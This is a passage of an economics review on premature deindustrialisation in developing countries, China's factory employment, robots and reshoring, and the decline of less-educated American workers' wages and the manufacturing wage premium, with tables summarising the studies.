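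One weakness of the test, which Rodrik acknowledges, is that a boom in oil, copper or soya also lowers both shares by drawing workers and money out of factories, and many Latin American and African countries had such booms. The other is that his own price data fit poorly with an explanation that works through prices. Latin America lost the largest share of factory jobs, yet the relative price of manufactured goods fell much less there than elsewhere, and in Mexico it stayed roughly flat. If prices didn't fall much, his equation implies that the main cause was probably slow productivity growth in the region's own factories. Rodrik partly accepts this, saying that Latin America could have industrialised as an open economy only if its factories had improved faster than those in the rest of the world.

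Evidence from Brazil bears more directly on trade. Between 1990 and 1995 the government cut its average tariff from about 30% to about 13%, with much deeper cuts in some industries than in others. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, measured each region's exposure using its industry mix and each industry's tariff cut. Regions that lost the most protection lost formal jobs (registered jobs covered by labour law) relative to other regions. The gap kept widening for two decades, even though it should have closed as people moved away or changed industry. One likely reason is that firms gradually stopped investing in the affected regions, so demand for workers there kept shrinking.

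Like the American studies of Chinese imports, this study compares regions and gives no national total. It also tracks only formal jobs, so it counts a machinist's job as lost even if he starts repairing cars for cash. Still, it shows that opening to trade can do lasting damage to industrial regions of a middle-income country even without China's export surge, which came later.

### The average country and the world total

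Rodrik's method gives every country the same weight, so Costa Rica counts as much as China. Haraguchi and colleagues argue that this is misleading. In their data, which cover more than 130 countries from 1970 to 2012, the average of individual developing countries' factory employment shares has fallen since 1991, but the share of all developing-country workers employed in factories has risen since 1990. Factories' share of world employment has hardly changed since 1970.

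An invented example shows how both can be true. One country has 750 million workers and ten others have 10 million each, and all of them start with 15% of their workers in factories. The big country's share then rises to 20% while the others' falls to 12%. The average share across the eleven countries falls from 15% to 12.7%, but factories now employ 19% of all workers.

Haraguchi and colleagues conclude that manufacturing offers developing countries as much as it ever did, and that a few took the opportunity while many failed to. Measures of concentration support the first part. Since the early 1990s, a growing share of developing countries' factory output has come from a few producers. The concentration of jobs rose less steadily, and fell for a few years around 2000.

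The second part doesn't follow so easily. If factory jobs are a roughly constant share of the world's jobs, and China, with a fifth of the world's people, takes a larger part of them, other countries must on average have a smaller part. Their decline might result from China's success rather than their own failure. Felipe and colleagues lean towards this reading. They find that the factory share of employment now typically peaks below 18%, where it often used to exceed 30%, and they attribute much of the change to the growing manufacturing abilities of some very populous countries. This is quite close to Rodrik's position, since he also cites the shift of production to East Asia.

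The claim that developing countries' combined share rose depends on the estimate of China's factory workforce. Haraguchi and colleagues explain in a footnote that the International Labour Organization's database assigned only 47.6% of China's industrial employment in 2012 to manufacturing, and the rest to construction, mining and utilities. In most comparable countries, manufacturing accounts for 60% or more. The researchers suspect that the low figure leaves out factories in towns and villages. With that figure, the combined share is flat from 1990 to 2010.

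Estimates of China's share of workers in factories differ by similar margins. Mehta, Felipe and Rhee, in *Manufacturing conundrum*, put the share in China, India and Bangladesh below 16%, while other researchers put China's at about 20%. In China's workforce of roughly 760 million, a gap of four percentage points is about 30 million people, more than twice the number of factory workers in the United States.

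### A revival, mostly in small workshops

*A manufacturing renaissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021) introduces a database of 51 economies, nearly all in Asia, Latin America and Africa, covering 1990 to 2018. It shows factory employment recovering in Asia and Africa, the two poorest of these regions.

| Average of countries | Share of employment, 1990 | 2010 | 2018 | Real share of GDP, 1990 | 2018 |
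|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Asia | 26.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 19.9% |
| Developing Asia | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latin America | 14.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 18.7% | 15.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

After adjusting for income and population, manufacturing's share of employment in sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Mauritius, was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. That would reverse more than half of the decline Rodrik found.

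Kruse and colleagues then changed their data step by step until they matched Rodrik's. With only the African countries he had used, the gain shrinks to 0.8 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Using the older employment figures as well turns it into a loss of 0.5 points, also not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding the older income figures makes the loss 1.8 points, which is statistically significant. The African revival therefore depends on which countries one includes and on revisions to national statistics, some of them very large. In 2014, for example, Nigeria nearly doubled its estimate of its GDP. Latin America's decline is much less sensitive to the choice of data.

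Some of these figures are very uncertain. In Ethiopia, labour force surveys show factory employment growing by 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013. Surveys of small workshops imply growth of 14.6% a year over nearly the same period, and censuses of larger factories imply 15.3% a year from 2010 to 2015. Kruse and colleagues combined several of these sources. Newer surveys tend to be better at finding small workshops, so some of the measured growth may come from businesses that already existed.

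The African growth, whatever its true size, differs from the kind that made South Korea rich. Kruse and colleagues estimated employment in unregistered firms by subtracting the workers in official industrial surveys, which mostly cover larger or registered firms, from the total. In the 12 African countries where they could do this, unregistered firms' share of employment rose by 1.1 points between the 1990s and the 2010s, while registered firms' share fell by 0.4 points. Registered firms were producing more with relatively fewer people. The small firms, which seem to be meeting local demand for cheap goods, took on workers without becoming much more productive, and manufacturing productivity in the region grew by only 0.1% a year in the 2010s. They may pay better than farming, but they are unlikely to catch up with factories in Viet Nam.

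The same database suggests that exporting does not protect factory jobs. In the 2010s, after allowing for income and population, the factory share of employment fell in countries that specialised in exporting manufactures and held steady in the others. Competition abroad probably forces exporters to use less labour. The published version of the study, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, uses its title to distinguish a renaissance in several middle-income countries from something closer to a first birth in Africa, a distinction the working paper lacked.

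Rodrik has since become more pessimistic about what factories can do, even where they hire. In his recent Social Europe column, *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, he writes that factory jobs and factory productivity rose together in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but now move in opposite directions in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India and even Viet Nam. He argues that this is because modern factories need skills and technology that poor countries lack. He estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's 2 billion workers have jobs that don't require a university education or face foreign competition, and he now puts more hope in raising productivity in shops, restaurants and other local services.

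### Farms, trade and efficiency

Rodrik's explanation is about trade, but a country's industrial employment could peak early and at a low level without any trade. Huneeus and Rogerson (2020), in *Heterogeneous Paths of Industrialization*, find that standard growth models can produce premature deindustrialisation from differences alone in how quickly productivity catches up in farming, industry and services. Differences in farm productivity growth account for most of the variation in peak industrial employment.

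Broadly, in such models, workers can leave the land only as fast as those who stay learn to grow more, because people have to eat. Meanwhile, rising productivity reduces the number of workers factories need, and rising incomes shift spending to services. If farms release workers quickly, many of them get factory jobs before these changes reduce the demand for factory labour. If farms release them slowly, factories already need fewer workers by the time they arrive, and manufacturing employment peaks at a low level. A poor country might then need better seed and irrigation rather than industrial policy.

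In Sposi, Yi and Zhang's model (*The Role of Trade in Premature Deindustrialization and Industry Polarization*, 2021), trade worsens premature deindustrialisation but doesn't cause it alone. It spreads the effects of faster technical progress in manufacturing from country to country, and it creates trade surpluses in some countries and deficits in others. The paper also finds that only specialisation through trade can explain industry polarisation, the widening gap between countries' manufacturing shares. These results partly reconcile Rodrik with Haraguchi and colleagues, because technology lowers the typical country's peak manufacturing share while trade determines which countries end up with the factories.

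| Explanation | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices after opening to trade | Brazil and most of Latin America | Viet Nam and Cambodia, which opened and gained factory jobs |
| Production concentrated in a few large countries | China's expansion in the 2000s | Africa in the 2010s, if its gain is real |
| Farm workers released too slowly | perhaps the poorest African countries | Argentina, which has few farm workers and whose factory share peaked in 1958 |
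| Growth of small unregistered workshops | Ethiopia and Tanzania | Viet Nam, where registered factories did much of the hiring |

This matching is approximate, and the explanations don't exclude one another. Mexico is hard to match with any of them. Its factory share peaked in 1980 and fell in most of the years after it joined a free trade area with the United States, then recovered somewhat after 2009. Rodrik points out that its manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since 1994 while its productivity has declined.

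An early peak is not necessarily bad for a country. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Fattal Jaef (2022) uses a different definition, counting deindustrialisation as premature only if it departs from the pace an efficient economy would have followed. He finds only ten such episodes, each of which cost less than 1% of consumption. A country that imports cheap shirts and moves its workers into other jobs may be making a sensible choice. But the estimate depends on what the efficient pace is taken to be, and anyone who thinks, as Rodrik did in 2016, that factories raise productivity in ways that other employers don't would expect a larger loss.

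### China

China is the hardest case for all of these accounts. Its factory share of employment fell in the late 1990s, when state-owned companies shed workers, then rose quickly after the country joined the WTO. In Kruse and colleagues' data it levelled off at around 20% in 2007, near the 21.5% peak that Rodrik estimates for the period before 1990 and well short of Britain's 32%. China's income per person in 2010 was roughly $8,000 in the dollars Rodrik uses, about midway between his two turning points. By those measures, the world's largest manufacturer peaked a little early and at a slightly low level.

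China's economic censuses, which count businesses and their staff every five years, found about 125 million people working in manufacturing in 2013 and about 105 million in 2018. The loss of 20 million jobs is four times what American factories lost between 2000 and 2016, and China's manufacturing output kept growing throughout. Kruse and colleagues' series shows no such fall, probably because it relies on population censuses where possible and the 2020 round came too late to be included. It also includes the self-employed, whom a count of companies misses. The business censuses are the better evidence on registered factories, though some of the missing workers may have moved to subcontractors or started their own workshops.

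The decline in China's factory employment may have slowed since 2018. Dividing the country's robot count by its robot density for 2025 gives at most about 124 million factory workers. That figure is higher than the 2018 count, but it may well cover more kinds of worker, so it doesn't prove that employment has recovered.

Robots have put some Chinese workers out of work. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households over several years and compared people whose local industries adopted many robots with people whose local industries adopted few. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (a typical difference between places) reduced pay and lowered employment by about 7.5%, with job losses mainly among the less educated. Those who kept their jobs worked longer hours, and older workers in exposed places retired earlier.

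These effects are large, but they come from comparing places, so they cannot be converted directly into a national figure. A rough upper limit suggests that robots explain only part of the national decline. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them installed after 2018. If each does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, the whole stock would directly account for about 6 million jobs, less than a third of the 20 million lost in the five years before 2018. The rest were presumably lost to other machinery, the closure of inefficient plants, cheaper countries such as Viet Nam, and competition from service employers for a workforce that had stopped growing, which means some workers probably left factories for better pay and were not displaced.

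### Robots in rich countries and jobs in poorer ones

If robots make it cheaper to weld car parts in Ohio, a carmaker may bring that work back from Mexico, which can eliminate jobs there. This is called reshoring. But the robots also lower the price of the car, so the company sells more cars and may need more foreign parts for the tasks that robots can't do. The evidence is divided on which effect is larger.

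In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) compared local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Areas whose industries were more exposed to American robots lost employment relative to other areas, and these losses were associated with weaker exports to the United States. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, Kugler and co-authors (2020) made a similar comparison for Colombia using social security records, and also found that American robots reduced employment in the places that competed with them. These records cover only formal jobs, and much work in Colombia is informal, so some of the people who disappear from them will still be working, usually in worse jobs.

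*Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) compared industries in many countries and reached a more optimistic result. When an industry in a rich country used more robots, it imported more from the same industry in less developed countries. In their model, robots in rich countries probably benefit poorer countries overall, because poorer countries can buy cheaper goods and sell more parts.

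The findings conflict less than they appear to. Artuc and co-authors also found that robot-using industries increased their imports from less developed countries, but increased their exports to them even more. A Colombian manufacturer could therefore face stronger foreign competition at home while trade was growing in both directions. The two country studies also compare areas with one another, so they don't capture gains from cheaper goods that all areas share. Mexico may be unusually exposed, since it sells so much to the United States and specialises in cars and electronics, where robots are most common.

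Manufacturing's share of total employment in Mexico rose again after 2009, even as the American car industry was installing large numbers of robots. It might have risen further without the robots, but companies' decisions to move parts and assembly work to Mexico seem to have mattered more.

### Chinese exports to other developing countries

Poorer countries import more Chinese goods now that the United States taxes those goods heavily, and the imports include cars, steel and machinery as well as clothes. In Rodrik's equation, a fall in the price of Chinese goods affects a small country's factories in the same way as a loss of productivity. Consumers benefit from cheaper goods, and businesses benefit from cheaper machines. But factories that make similar products lose workers unless their own productivity rises as fast as prices fall.

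The producers that expanded in Africa in the 2010s are probably the most vulnerable. They sell simple goods to local customers, they have barely raised their productivity, and cheap Chinese clothes compete directly with what they make. In his column on his change of mind, Rodrik describes competition with China in a country's home market as one of the main obstacles to industrialising today.

Manufacturing's real share of GDP fell between 2015 and 2024 in both Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, which fits this worry but doesn't prove it. Recessions, debt and falling commodity prices hit many of the same countries, and in Latin America the decline began long before. To isolate China's effect, researchers would have to compare regions within these countries, as Dix-Carneiro and Kovak did for Brazil's tariff cuts. The most recent surge in exports is too new for such a study.

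At the start of 2026 Mexico raised tariffs, in some cases to 50%, on many goods, including cars, steel, textiles and clothing, from China and other Asian countries with which it has no trade agreement. The tariffs should help Mexican mills that sell at home. Unless exporters can reclaim the duty, the tariffs will also raise costs for the assembly plants that use Asian parts to make goods for the American market. Those plants employ a large part of Mexico's factory workforce.

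## What happened to the wages of workers with the least education

For most of the years after 1980, demand from other American employers was too weak to keep the loss of factory jobs from lowering less-educated workers' pay. Men who did not finish high school earned less after inflation than their predecessors, and the pay of people with only a high school diploma fell far behind that of college graduates. The extra pay that factories once offered production workers also shrank. Low wages began to catch up around 2015, but the most recent data suggest that this has stopped.

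People who say that low-skill workers lost out may mean that their real wages fell, that the skill premium rose or that the manufacturing wage premium shrank. Suppose that, after adjusting for inflation, a factory assembler earned $20 an hour in both 2000 and 2020, while a cleaner's pay rose from $18 to $20 and a graduate's from $36 to $44. The assembler's real wage did not fall, but the skill premium, here how much more the graduate earned than the assembler, rose from 80% to 120%, and the manufacturing wage premium over cleaning fell from 11% to zero.

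### Real pay in the United States

Men who did not finish high school were the clearest losers. Their inflation-adjusted earnings fell by about 15% between 1980 and the mid-2010s, while those of graduates rose substantially, according to Robohub's *Study automation drives income inequality*. Part of the fall may come from a change in who belongs to the group. Many older workers in 1980 had no diploma, but this is much rarer now, so today's group is smaller and probably more disadvantaged in other ways.

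Since 2000, wages have more often stagnated than fallen. After inflation, median weekly earnings for people with only a four-year degree were $1,587 in 2000 and $1,580 in 2025, according to the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money's *25 years of flat wages* (2026), and high school graduates did very slightly better. These medians don't show what happened to the lowest-paid members of each group.

### The gap between graduates and everyone else

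According to Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, the American college premium (college graduates' pay relative to that of high school graduates) rose from 1980 to 2015 and has been flat since. Others think the growth ended earlier. An economist interviewed in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* says the premium has been flat since 2000, though still high. *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* finds that it grew fast in the 1980s, more slowly afterwards and essentially not at all between 2010 and 2015.

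The timing makes it hard to attribute the growth of the skill premium to the collapse of factory employment. The premium grew fastest in the 1980s, when the number of factory jobs fell by 7.4%, and slowly or not at all between 2000 and 2007, when it fell by a fifth.

Katz explains the premium as the result of a race between education and technology. New technology raises employers' demand for graduates, and colleges supply more of them. In the standard version of this model, graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes, and the premium follows from their relative numbers:

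*yearly change in the college premium = (growth in demand for graduates − growth in supply of graduates) ÷ elasticity of substitution*

Demand and supply here mean the demand for and supply of graduates relative to less educated workers. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which employers shift their hiring away from graduates when graduates become 1% more expensive relative to those workers. Suppose it is 2 and relative demand grows by 4% a year. If relative supply grows by 3% a year, graduates' relative pay rises by 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. If supply growth slows to 2%, their relative pay rises by 1% a year, or about 22% over 20 years.

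Growth in Americans' schooling slowed from nearly 0.8 years per decade of birth for people born between 1876 and 1951 to 0.27 years for those born between 1951 and 1993. Katz attributes much of the rise in the college wage premium after 1980 to this slowdown, combined with strong demand for graduates as computers spread.

The theory works much better before 2000 than after. Katz estimates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33% between 2000 and 2023. The theory also predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than graduates receive. INET's *Labor Day 2025 the great crash of the economists* (2025) treats this as a failure of the whole theory. That seems too harsh, because the theory still fits a century of earlier data, but something evidently weakened the demand for graduates after 2000. Artificial intelligence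 was not the cause, because the premium began to flatten long before companies used it widely.

Falling real wages are also hard to explain with the simple race model. A technology that makes engineers more productive usually raises the pay of the people who work alongside them, so assemblers should fall behind engineers without becoming poorer. An explanation of falling pay has to include something that removes assemblers' work.

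### Europe

Many economists in the 1990s thought that the same fall in demand for less educated workers had lowered wages in the United States and reduced employment in Europe, where unions and minimum wages had held pay up.

Germany fits this story only until the mid-1990s. *From Sick Man of Europe to Economic Superstar* (Dustmann, Fitzenberger and co-authors, 2014) shows that real wages in the lower part of the West German distribution then fell for more than a decade, and attributes the fall largely to wage bargaining moving from whole industries to individual firms. Low-paid German workers therefore lost ground too, although Germany lost fewer factory jobs than the United States. In 2015 Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour, which raised pay at the bottom.

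### How much of the gap automation explains

Automation can lower real wages because it takes over the tasks that a group of workers used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, sort American workers into groups by characteristics such as schooling, age and sex, and estimate how much of each group's work machines took over. They call this task displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022) defines it, for each group, as the sum over all industries of three numbers multiplied together:

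*(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's specialisation in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)*

Acemoglu and Restrepo check whether groups of workers with more task displacement had slower wage growth. Suppose the labour share in car making falls by 20%. If men with a high school diploma earn 40% of their pay in that industry and are 1.5 times as specialised in its routine jobs as its average worker, their task displacement is 12% (0.40 × 1.5 × 20%). If women with a university degree earn 10% of their pay there and are 0.4 times as specialised, their task displacement is 0.8% (0.10 × 0.4 × 20%).

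Acemoglu says that task displacement explains 50% to 70% of the changes in wage inequality between groups of workers from 1980 to about 2016. The automation behind this displacement includes self-checkout machines and call-centre software as well as factory equipment. It brought only modest productivity gains, as in a table plant where the machines were only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced.

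This estimate covers only differences between groups, and much of the recent growth in inequality has been among graduates, at the very top. Katz attributes 54% of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980 to higher returns to education beyond high school. Multiplying the two estimates would attribute about a third of the total rise to automation, but this is only a rough guide because they sort workers differently.

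The labour share is also an imperfect sign of automation, because it can fall when imports close an industry's most labour-intensive plants. In the invented furniture industry, the formula would count jobs lost this way as displaced tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this with a version that counts only the part of the fall predicted by measures of automation, but they acknowledge that some offshoring remains in their measure.

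In a 2024 paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, the same two economists argue that firms automate first where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, because those jobs offer the largest savings. The workers lose that extra pay as well as the task. They attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to the lost extra pay.

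Industrial robots on their own had a much smaller effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowers average wages by 0.77% locally and 0.42% nationally. For someone earning $40,000 a year, the national effect is $168. American employers added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so robots can account for very little of a 15% fall in pay. The loss was presumably larger than average for people with little schooling, since robots mainly replaced routine manual jobs.

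Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised wages in the 17 countries they studied, but average wages can rise while some workers' wages fall. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Anders Humlum's study of Danish firms and their employees, estimates that industrial robots raised average real wages in Denmark by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4%. Older production workers lost the most because younger ones could still move into technical jobs.

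### Unions, minimum wages and trade

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that weaker unions and firms' growing market power did not play a major role in the widening wage gaps between groups of workers. These changes could still have had a large effect on particular workers. Higher pay for union members is one of the main reasons factory work used to pay well, as the evidence on the manufacturing wage premium below shows.

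The minimum wage matters most for the lowest-paid workers. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by about 40%. That freeze and inflation, rather than automation, cut the minimum's buying power by roughly 30% in the decade when the pay gap grew fastest.

Import competition lowered pay mostly outside the factories. In their 2013 study of Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered average weekly wages in an area by about 0.75%, but they found no clear fall in manufacturing wages. One likely reason is that plants dismissed their lowest-paid workers first, which kept the average up. The people who lost factory jobs then competed for work in shops, restaurants and warehouses.

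Pierce and colleagues followed people who worked in American manufacturing in 2000 and compared their median earnings seven years later:

| Where they worked in 2007 | Change in median earnings | After inflation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | +33% | +10% |
| Still in manufacturing | +27% | +5% |
| Administrative and support services, mainly temp agencies | −22% | −35% |

Some of the difference comes from the workers themselves, since those who end up at temp agencies have often been out of work first. Growth was slower on each of these paths in the counties most exposed to the end of the tariff threat against China, which suggests that trade was also responsible.

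### Does factory work still pay more?

Published estimates of the American manufacturing wage premium range from zero to 35%, mostly because economists choose different groups of workers to compare.

Factories might pay more than other employers for similar workers because they make higher profits per employee and share some of them, as Elvery and Dunn (2021) suggest in *Manufacturing Wage Premiums Have Diverged between Production and Nonproduction Workers*. Firms may also pay extra to keep people whose skills are specific to one plant, to discourage absence, or to make up for noise and rigid shifts. Danger explains little of the difference, since Planet Money's *What makes manufacturing jobs special?* reports 2.5 fatal injuries per 100,000 factory workers in 2023, against 12.9 in transport and warehousing.

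#### The case that the premium has gone

In the payroll figures, average hourly pay grew by 2.3% a year in manufacturing between 2006 and 2019, and by 2.6% in the private sector as a whole. The two averages met in April 2018, and factory pay has been lower since. *Are Manufacturing Jobs Still Good Jobs?*, a Federal Reserve Board paper by Bayard, Cajner and colleagues (2024), describes this as the disappearance of the manufacturing wage premium.

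These averages do not compare similar workers. Bayard and colleagues therefore used a household survey to compare factory production workers with people in similar occupations elsewhere, allowing for age, schooling, union membership and other characteristics. On this measure, the wage premium for factory work peaked at 4% in the 1990s and fell to 1.5% in the 2010s.

Elvery and Dunn, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the same survey and found that production workers' wage premium for working in manufacturing fell from 12% in 1983–1986 to 4% in 2015–2018. For other factory staff, from janitors to chief executives, it fell only from 18% to 14%. But among these other staff, the premium for people without a high school diploma dropped from 16% to 5%.

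The Cleveland figures are probably higher partly because they include the effect of unions. Comparing union members only with other union members removes from the premium any extra pay that factory workers get because their plant has a union. Elvery and Dunn also compare production workers with everyone outside manufacturing, not only with people in similar occupations.

#### The case that it survives

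Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Industry Wage Differentials*, followed about 112 million American workers from one employer to another between 2010 and 2018. If people usually earn more when they move to a certain workplace and less when they leave it, the difference is due to the workplace, not the workers. Each industry's wage premium is the average of its workplace effects, measured relative to restaurants.

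The estimated pay gap between manufacturing and restaurants is 0.35 in logarithms, which Planet Money reports as a 35% raise for someone who leaves a restaurant for a factory. But almost every industry pays more than restaurants. The average gap for all industries other than manufacturing is about 0.22, so factory work pays roughly 14% more than other work. That is not far from the 10% that Elvery and Dunn find when they combine production workers with all other factory staff.

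| Study | Whose pay | Compared with | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayard and colleagues | production workers | similar occupations in other sectors | 1.5% (2010s) |
| Elvery and Dunn | production workers | all workers outside manufacturing | 4% (2015–2018) |
| Elvery and Dunn | other factory staff | all workers outside manufacturing | 14% (2015–2018) |
| Card and colleagues | everyone in manufacturing | average of all other industries | about 14% (2010–2018) |

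#### Why the methods differ

A survey compares different people who look alike on paper, and it can record a degree but not how quickly someone learns. Card and colleagues also made this kind of comparison, and in their survey data, manufacturing pays only about 7% more than other industries. But the survey overstates how well other industries pay. The premium over restaurants in finance, for instance, is 0.52 in the survey but 0.32 when they follow workers, because banks hire people who would earn a lot anywhere. In manufacturing, the two methods give nearly the same premium (0.37 and 0.35).

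Tracking people who switch industries has the opposite bias. A cook with a well-paid restaurant job will leave it only for a good offer, while a cook in a badly paid one will take almost any factory job. Suppose factories pay 35 points more than restaurants on average, and a cook moves from a restaurant paying 10 points above its industry's average to a factory paying 10 points below its own. The cook gains 15 points, and an economist who knew only the industries would mistake those 15 points for the factory premium. Card and colleagues avoid this by measuring each workplace separately. In their data, people who change industries receive only about half the difference between the two industries' premiums.

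The study by Card and colleagues is the best evidence that factories pay comparable workers more than other employers do, but it is less informative about production workers. The tax records include quarterly earnings but not hours. Factory weeks are long, and someone who moves from a 35-hour week to a 42-hour week earns 20% more at the same hourly wage. The study leaves out many part-time jobs, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

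The records don't show occupations either. Card and colleagues report similar premiums for more and less educated workers in the same industry, but they assume that each workplace pays everyone the same percentage premium and then average those premiums separately for each group. Their result shows that the two groups work for employers that pay similar premiums, but the method can't test whether an assembler gets as large a premium as an engineer in the same plant. Elvery and Dunn's results suggest that the assembler's premium is much smaller.

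#### Which factory jobs disappeared

Factory pay varies widely by industry. On Card and colleagues' scale, which measures pay premiums relative to restaurants, clothing and leather makers pay a premium of 0.15 and furniture makers 0.19, both below the 0.24 in transport and warehousing. Makers of cars and other transport equipment pay 0.43, and primary metals makers pay 0.48.

A furniture worker who moves to an average warehouse or transport job would therefore gain about 5%, while a car worker who makes the same move would lose about 17%. This suggests that many of the jobs lost when clothing and furniture plants closed, in industries where Chinese competition was fierce, didn't pay especially well for the people in them. Robots went mainly into car plants, so each worker they displaced probably lost more pay. The calculation leaves out months without work and lost seniority.

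#### Why the premium fell

Weaker unions explain more than 70% of the decline in the wage premium across manufacturing industries since the 1990s, according to Bayard and colleagues. In their data, the share of manufacturing workers in unions fell from 25% in the 1990s to 14% in the 2010s. Unionised factory workers' wage advantage over non-union workers elsewhere also shrank, from 21% to 14%.

This explanation does not cover non-union factory workers, whose premium also fell, from 5.7% to 2.4%. Bayard and colleagues find no significant link between that decline and union membership. Elvery and Dunn put more weight on the loss of production jobs through trade and automation, which left more people competing for the remaining ones. The explanations overlap, since a union has less bargaining power when its members could easily lose their jobs to imports or machines.

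Fewer workers with little schooling now earn whatever remains of the manufacturing wage premium, because manufacturers employ fewer of them. Dicandia notes that the manufacturing workforce has become more educated as the premium has shrunk. Planet Money reports that Gordon Hanson and Enrico Moretti define good jobs as those in industries with wage premiums in the top third. Manufacturing provided almost 40% of these jobs in 1980 and provides about 20% now.

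### The recovery of low pay after 2015

From about 2015, wages grew faster for American workers at the bottom of the wage distribution than for those at the top, and much faster after the pandemic. Low pay should have kept falling behind if machines and imports had been pushing wages down steadily. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) estimate that the faster growth at the bottom undid about a third of the previous four decades' increase in the gap between high and low wages. They attribute much of this narrowing to employers competing for scarce workers, since young people without degrees could easily leave for a better offer. Many states had also raised their minimum wages.

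The recovery in low wages is good evidence that they depend heavily on how many employers are hiring. It is weaker evidence against an effect of automation on wages. The world's stock of industrial robots more than doubled during these years, but robots affect relatively few jobs at a time, and a shortage of workers can raise wages by more than robots lower them. The recovery was also among people with low pay, who do not always have little schooling.

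The recovery may also explain part of the decline in the manufacturing wage premium. Bayard and colleagues point out that manufacturers face growing competition for workers from low-wage sectors. When restaurants and warehouses raise pay, factory work becomes less attractive by comparison, even if factory wages don't fall.

In 2025, however, pay for the lowest-paid quarter of workers grew more slowly than pay for the highest-paid quarter, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker. Some of the lowest-paid workers also receive less than the legal minimum. Fallick (2026), in *A Fracturing Wage Floor?*, finds that likely minimum-wage violations in the ten most populous states were more common in 2025 than in any earlier year on record, though the average underpayment peaked in 2023. Some of the increase may come from higher minimum wages, since an employer who has always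 paid $12 an hour breaks the law once the minimum reaches $15. Katz describes the narrowing of American wage inequality over the last decade as modest and says inequality is still historically high.

### Wages in Brazil, India and China

Textbook trade theory predicts that opening to trade will help less educated workers in poor countries, because those countries have many of them and should specialise in goods that use their labour. Evidence from Brazil and India shows that people in regions that lost trade protection could still do badly.

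Brian Kovak found in 2013 that when Brazil cut tariffs in the early 1990s, wages fell by about 4 percentage points more in regions where the cuts reduced the prices of local products by 10 points more. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak showed that the effect on a region's formal-sector earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10.

India's tariff cuts of the 1990s had a similar effect on living standards. Petia Topalova compared rural districts and found that poverty fell and household spending grew more slowly where local industries lost more protection. The effect was strongest for the poorest people and in states whose labour laws made it hard for workers to change jobs. Poverty was falling in India as a whole, so the exposed districts gained less than others but did not necessarily become poorer.

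Robots have lowered pay in China too. Giuntella, Lu and Wang found that a typical difference in exposure to robots reduced hourly earnings by about 9%, mostly among less educated workers. Workers made up for some of the lost income by working longer hours.

### Exposure to newer robots

Older industrial robots mostly did repetitive work at fixed stations, which limited the jobs they could affect. Developers hope that robots controlled by AI models will handle unfamiliar objects and move around places that nobody has arranged for them. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) estimates which American occupations depend most on the abilities these robots are meant to have.

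The exposure measure starts from a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET, an American database of job requirements. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job. The measure covers 774 occupations and is standardised, so zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation.

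| | Average exposure in the lowest group | Average exposure in the highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations ranked by required schooling | +0.85 | −1.22 |
| Occupations ranked by median wage | +0.23 | −0.65 |

Jobs that need the least schooling are the most exposed, and exposure is much more strongly related to schooling than to pay. The 20 most exposed occupations include airline pilots, pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and lorry drivers. Exposure to language models follows nearly the opposite pattern, with office and professional jobs at the top.

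Several of the industries most exposed to newer robots, including trucking, warehousing and parts of construction, also offer work to people without degrees who have left a factory. Older robots mainly threatened manufacturing jobs, so displaced workers could look for similar work elsewhere. If the newer robots become cheap and reliable, some of those alternatives may shrink at the same time.

Exposure measures how closely the abilities a job requires match what developers want robots to do. It doesn't show that a robot can do the job, that buying one would save an employer money, or that the worker would lose out as a result. A robot that lifts heavy boxes could replace a warehouse worker or let the same worker carry on to a later age. Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on what automation might affect. They advise reading it as a ranking, because language models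 can rank items correctly while getting the levels wrong.

Cost could reverse part of the ranking. Firms use robots only where they are cheaper than workers, so low pay protects a job from automation to some extent. Sewing machine operators are the second most exposed occupation in the index, but they earn little, and clothing makers have been moving production to countries with lower wages for decades instead of automating.

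## What became of the workers and places that lost factory jobs

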